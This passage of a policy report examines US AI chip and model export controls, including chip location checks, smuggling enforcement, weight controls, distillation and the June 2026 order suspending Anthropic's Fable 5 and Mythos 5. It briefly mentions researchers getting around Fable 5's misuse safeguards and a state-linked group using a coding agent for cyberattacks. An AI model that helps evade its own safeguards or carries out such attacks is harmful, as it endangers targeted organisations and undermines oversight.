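A server can check a chip's location by timing its response. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers up to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing its own version of this check. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

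The method has to allow extra delay because ordinary internet routes are slow, and a smuggler with a faster private line could exploit that allowance. A smuggler could also take over one of the trusted servers. Dunlap, a former BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (*Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, 2025) that false alarms would waste investigators' time and that paperwork and end-use checks were more realistic.

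Chips in shipping crates cannot respond to location checks, so the checks would not catch smugglers in transit. But if a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre still had not responded after several months, investigators would know which buyer to visit. Location checks do not address remote access, because a rented chip stays in its approved location.

### Blacklisting offenders

The Entity List lets Washington punish one company without restricting a whole country, but it has worked slowly. Commerce added Megaspeed about two years after the investigation began, and had listed nobody since October 2025. Owners of a listed company can also set up a new one under another name. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to many affiliates of listed companies, but BIS suspended it a month later after trade talks with China (Timura and Toussaint, 2026, *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's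 BIS Shake-Up*).

### Loose rules or weak enforcement?

The smuggling cases point mainly to weak enforcement. Shipping these chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout, and the accused allegedly used false documents that might also have fooled a licensing officer. BIS also neglected an existing rule. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that when BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences, it let subsidiaries that had bought chips without a licence keep using them until further notice.

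Chinese companies' remote access to chips grew mainly because the rules allowed it. The companies could rent chips openly, and Southeast Asian data centres could buy them without a licence, so regulators would have found few violations even with better enforcement.

A licence requirement can also make enforcement easier, because officials review the buyer before the chips are shipped. According to the Super Micro indictment, the Southeast Asian buyer had no room to store or use all the servers it ordered. A licensing officer who asked for floor plans and power contracts might have noticed this. But BIS's licensing staff are overstretched too. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that staff turnover of nearly 20% and reviews lasting months have cut the number of licences BIS processes by about a quarter. Applications from five more countries will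 add to the queue.

Most reported smuggling cases of the last two years ran through Southeast Asia, where buyers needed no licence, and few ran through the Gulf, where they did. This is rough evidence that licences help prevent smuggling. But licence-free sales do not lead to large-scale smuggling everywhere, since German buyers needed no licence either and no comparable German case has emerged. Southeast Asia's busy ports and close business ties with China probably matter as well.

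The United States has also approved direct sales to China, clearing nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling in 2024 and 2025 combined is 466,000 chips. China turned away many of the approved chips, so fewer were delivered, but a policymaker worried about Chinese computing power would have to count both direct sales and smuggling.

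Trade records may soon provide a better test of the November rule. If the gap between Malaysian and Chinese figures for server trade closes while a similar gap opens between China's figures and those of a country that still needs no licence, the rule will have moved the smuggling elsewhere.

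## What happens when model weights and model access are controlled or released

A company in Frankfurt can use an American AI model without owning any chips, by sending questions over the internet to a data centre in Virginia. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off this access too. Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for customers everywhere in response to a Commerce Department order, which the department lifted 18 days later. Few other episodes come as close to testing the effects of loosening a US control on AI models.

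### Three ways to share a model

An American developer can give an ally a model's weights, run the model on servers in the ally's territory, or let the ally use it over the internet.

| What the ally gets | What it can do | Who can cut it off | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Run the model on its own computers, retrain it and keep it for good | Nobody | Theft, onward copying, removal of safeguards |
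| A local copy that the developer controls | Use the model while its data stays in the country | The developer, or Washington through the developer | Theft by staff or intruders, seizure by the host government |
| Access over the internet | Send questions and receive answers | The developer, or Washington through the developer | Misuse through ordinary accounts, copying of the model from its answers |

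A German intelligence agency that wants to analyse secret files on a network with no internet connection needs the weights or a local copy of the model. With the weights, it could also retrain the model on those files, and no American would see its questions. But anyone who holds the weights, including someone who stole them from the agency, can train the safeguards out of the model.

As a compromise, the developer can provide a local copy of the model but keep the weights encrypted until they reach the chip, so that staff at a data centre in Frankfurt, for example, can maintain the machines without being able to read the model. This makes theft harder, though a host government with months of physical access to the hardware could still try to break the protection.

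When customers use a model over the internet, its developer can watch for misuse. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The group used ordinary commercial accounts, so keeping the weights in America did not prevent the attack. But Anthropic could detect the campaign because the agent ran on its own service, which would not have been possible if the group had been running stolen weights in China.

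Access to a model over the internet moves the least abroad, because the computers, the weights and most of the profit stay with American companies. Running a copy in the host country moves computing power there. Handing over the weights transfers a finished product but only part of the know-how, because the weights do not reveal what data the developer used or how it trained the model.

### Copying a model from its answers

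A rival can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In "distillation", the rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones.

Developers forbid this but find it hard to detect. Suppose a rival wants 10 million answers and spreads the questions over 2,000 accounts. Each account sends 5,000 questions, or 100 a day for 50 days, which is no more than a busy programmer might send.

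Blocking access by country doesn't stop companies from getting it through subsidiaries elsewhere. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* recounts a Financial Times finding that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. These sales were legal, but OpenAI later suspended users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation.

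American officials accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its open-weight model Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it. Just Security calls the accusation technically weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have mattered. The dates support his view, since the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot could have learned from older American models, but the officials' accusation was about Fable 5.

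### The control on closed weights

The Diffusion Framework of January 2025 put closed weights under a new classification, 4E091. It covered models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from. Training a model that uses 1 trillion parameters for each token on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. The 49,900 H100s that Poland could have bought under its basic cap would train this model in about two months if they ran at 40% of their top speed.

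Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes three exemptions:

- **Published weights:** Open-weight models needed no licence, however powerful they were.
- **Models built on published weights:** A company could adapt an open model and keep the result closed if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- **Weaker closed models:** A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than that of the most powerful open model.

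Under the last exemption, the threshold would have risen with the best open models. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have been free to export. BIS would have gained little by restricting the closed model, because foreign buyers could have downloaded the open one, which had more training.

Counting operations is a poor way to measure what a model can do. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that estimate is right, matching the performance of a model at the threshold would take only a quarter as many operations 16 months later, so the new model would escape the control. Chip thresholds have the opposite problem, because they cover more ordinary chips as chips improve.

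BIS would have presumptively approved licences to export weights above the threshold to the eighteen favoured allies and presumptively denied them for everyone else, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Poland was not one of the eighteen, so although it could have bought tens of thousands of chips, it probably would not have received the weights of a leading closed model.

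The control also applied to some models that foreign developers trained on chips subject to American export controls. A French developer that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris could have needed an American licence to send the weights to Warsaw.

BIS rescinded the Framework, including 4E091, in November 2026, before any developer had to comply with it. The removal therefore provides no evidence about the effects of looser controls. Developers had been free to send closed weights to allies throughout, and they kept them closed mainly because the weights are their most valuable property.

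### The June 2026 order, by date

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are closely related. Fable 5 was the public version, and Anthropic had blocked it from doing many cybersecurity tasks.

- **2 June:** President Trump orders agencies to set up a system in which developers can volunteer their best models for government review before release.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.
- **12 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick writes to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, uses either model. Anthropic switches both off for everyone.
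- **26 June:** A second letter lets a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stays off.
- **30 June:** Lutnick lifts the controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns worldwide with tighter safeguards. Mythos 5 remains limited to approved American organisations.

Officials reportedly acted because researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could do the same things and that the finding did not justify a recall. An unnamed White House official called the order a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

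The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the order bound the developer regardless of which company delivered the service. At first, the order made no exception for allies, even for Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

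### Why treating access as an export was new

The June letter went against BIS's long-held view, given in its advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software on an American server is not an export.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mondaq. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a licence for items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Officials had a factual basis for worrying about those services, but nobody had used the rule to require licences for all foreigners, including Canadians and Germans.

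The order also broadened what counts as a deemed export. A German engineer in California can learn to operate an American server without a licence, but the June letter required one to type a question into Fable 5. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from deemed-export licensing because it worried about the effect on business in the United States.

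Under a narrower reading of the order, which is easier to defend, BIS could control certain answers without claiming power over every use of a model. Working attack code that a model writes for a foreign user may resemble the technical information that export law has long covered, while a summary of a rental contract does not. But the letter covered all uses, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that neither companies nor officials know where responsibility for access begins and ends.

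An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce withdrew the controls within weeks, so a court may never decide the question. BIS relied on a similar view of access in November 2026, when it limited Chinese companies' ability to rent chips.

### What allies said and what they did

Allied leaders objected at once. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them. *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026) described panic in Europe over AI sovereignty. Macron had called for European independence in technology for years, so his warning shows that the French government objected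 to the order, but not that the order changed its plans.

American commentators warn of lasting damage. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the order undermined the administration's own drive to export American AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says countries that fear being cut off may turn from American AI to other products, probably Chinese ones. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that European and Asian customers are already looking for alternatives, but gives no figures for how many have left.

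Public spending is stronger evidence than a speech, but most of the known programmes started too early to be a response. Britain opened the £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026, and a group of British companies was already building a national open-weight model. In June, the government published a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including a £750 million supercomputer for 2030, but a plan of that size takes more than two weeks to prepare. The growing share of projects in the CNAS index with no disclosed foreign partner is equally weak evidence, because governments had planned many of those projects before June.

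Usage data can mislead in a similar way. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' questions to many models, all came from Chinese companies. That ranking covered the previous week, most of it before the order. By mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but cheap models attract heavy use. If Chinese models cost $1 per million tokens and the rest $10, a 61% share of tokens would account for only about 14% of spending. OpenRouter's users have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are a poor guide to what a bank in Frankfurt would do.

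A better test would use the fact that Americans lost Fable 5 for the same 19 days. They suffered the same interruption but had less reason to fear that their nationality would cost them access again. The extra harm to foreign customers' trust would then be roughly:

effect = (change in foreign customers' spending) − (change in American customers' spending)

Anthropic and the cloud companies have the sales records to work this out, but outsiders do not.

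According to public evidence, the order caused alarm and a lawsuit but no measured loss of allied customers. This is only weakly reassuring, because 18 days is very short compared with the years Gulf states waited for armed drones. Customers can also switch models much faster than they can replace drones or chips. A company that uses a model over the internet can often switch to another within days, so a supplier can lose customers and win them back quickly.

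The order was also only partly lifted. Fortune (2026) argued on 2 July that Washington was still running a de facto licensing system while denying it, and that officials were improvising the rules. On 26 June another developer had released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government, at the government's request. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile. A Frankfurt company regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but there was no published rule on whether it would get access to the next model or keep that access.

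### How far behind the open models are

How much a cut-off harms an ally depends on which other models it can run. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated the overall gap from benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity alone. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests models, made earlier estimates.

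| Estimate | Open-weight model | Gap behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, cybersecurity only | Best available | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo, from Amazon (United States) | About 6 months |

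The estimates use different methods, so the drop from eight months to three may overstate how fast the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. But they all imply that an ally that lost access to closed models today could use an open model about as good as the best closed ones from earlier in 2026. Few users would be much worse off when translating documents or answering customers.

Cybersecurity is different because a defender's needs depend on what attackers have. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the original Kimi K3 against leading closed models. In one test, the models tried to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, a program that runs code in web browsers. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

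The other test was a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds 40% of the time would still sometimes finish just once. The testers had also turned off many of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than these scores imply.

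These tests measured attack skills, but the same skills help defenders find flaws before anyone exploits them. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database software. Only attackers had known about the flaw until then, and developers fixed it before they could exploit it. A defender whose model is six months out of date might miss a flaw like this that an attacker with a newer model would find.

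### Who could take the open models away

An ally that has downloaded an open model can still lose access to the next version. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. Drawing on a July 2026 analysis by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries using Chinese open models as insurance against Washington are exposed if Beijing changes its mind, for example after someone uses those models to attack Chinese interests.

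If an ally stores a model that is three months behind the newest models and receives no new versions, the stored model will be about 15 months behind a year later. Downloading the weights therefore protects a hospital or tax office for some time, but a cyber-defence agency for a much shorter time.

Washington may interfere with this fallback too. American officials have floated limits on the use of Chinese open models, and two groups of companies objected in letters in July. One letter represented 179 founders and companies. In the other, a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and France's Mistral argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Some signatories sell chips, cloud services or open models, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. Such limits would strengthen Woodward and Rogoyski's case for storing weights locally, since a download site can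 close.

American open-weight models would give allies a fallback without making them rely on China. A German ministry could run Amazon's Ergo on Nvidia chips in Berlin, and neither company could turn the model off. But the United States cannot publish weights for allies alone, because Chinese laboratories can download them on the same day. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A government that wants to favour allies therefore has to use closed models and give allies either private copies of the weights or access to the models.

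### Giving allies the means to defend themselves

Allies have a strong claim to good models for cyber defence. An attack on a German hospital or a Polish power company can also hurt American firms that share their software and networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, so attackers can afford to try often. If the United States withholds the newest models from allied defenders, attackers may still get similar abilities from open weights or ordinary commercial accounts.

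Sharing the weights themselves creates more places to steal them from. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes 38 kinds of attack on weights, and recommends keeping copies on only a few closely watched systems. If each of n holders has a probability p of losing the weights in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The probabilities below are invented, but they show how fast the risk grows.

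| Number of holders | If each has a 2% risk a year | If each has a 0.5% risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 18 | 30.5% | 8.6% |

If all eighteen favoured allies held a copy of the weights, each would need to keep its yearly risk of theft to about 0.11% for the combined risk to match a single holder's 2%. In practice a thief would look for the holder with the weakest security, so that holder's risk matters more than the average.

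The harm from a theft of model weights depends on the gap between closed and open models. If China can already download a model three months behind the best, stealing the best one on sale would advance it by roughly three months, or six to seven months in cybersecurity. It would also need enough chips to run the model. Theft of a much stronger, unreleased model would do more harm. A narrow gap therefore makes sharing weights with allies less dangerous, but it also means that allies gain less from receiving them.

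Most allied defenders do not need the weights. They can use a model over the internet to sort through alerts and check code, and older models handle much of this work well. They do need assurance that their access will last, and providing it does not weaken US security as long as the developer can still cut off misused accounts. Agencies with secret networks have a better case for a local copy, and a handful of well-guarded copies would add far less risk than eighteen sets of weights.

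The US government already has a workable method for choosing who gets access. The letter of 26 June exempted named organisations and their foreign employees two weeks after the original order. Officials could have put the British and German cyber-security agencies on the same list, but the partners the government approved that day were American.
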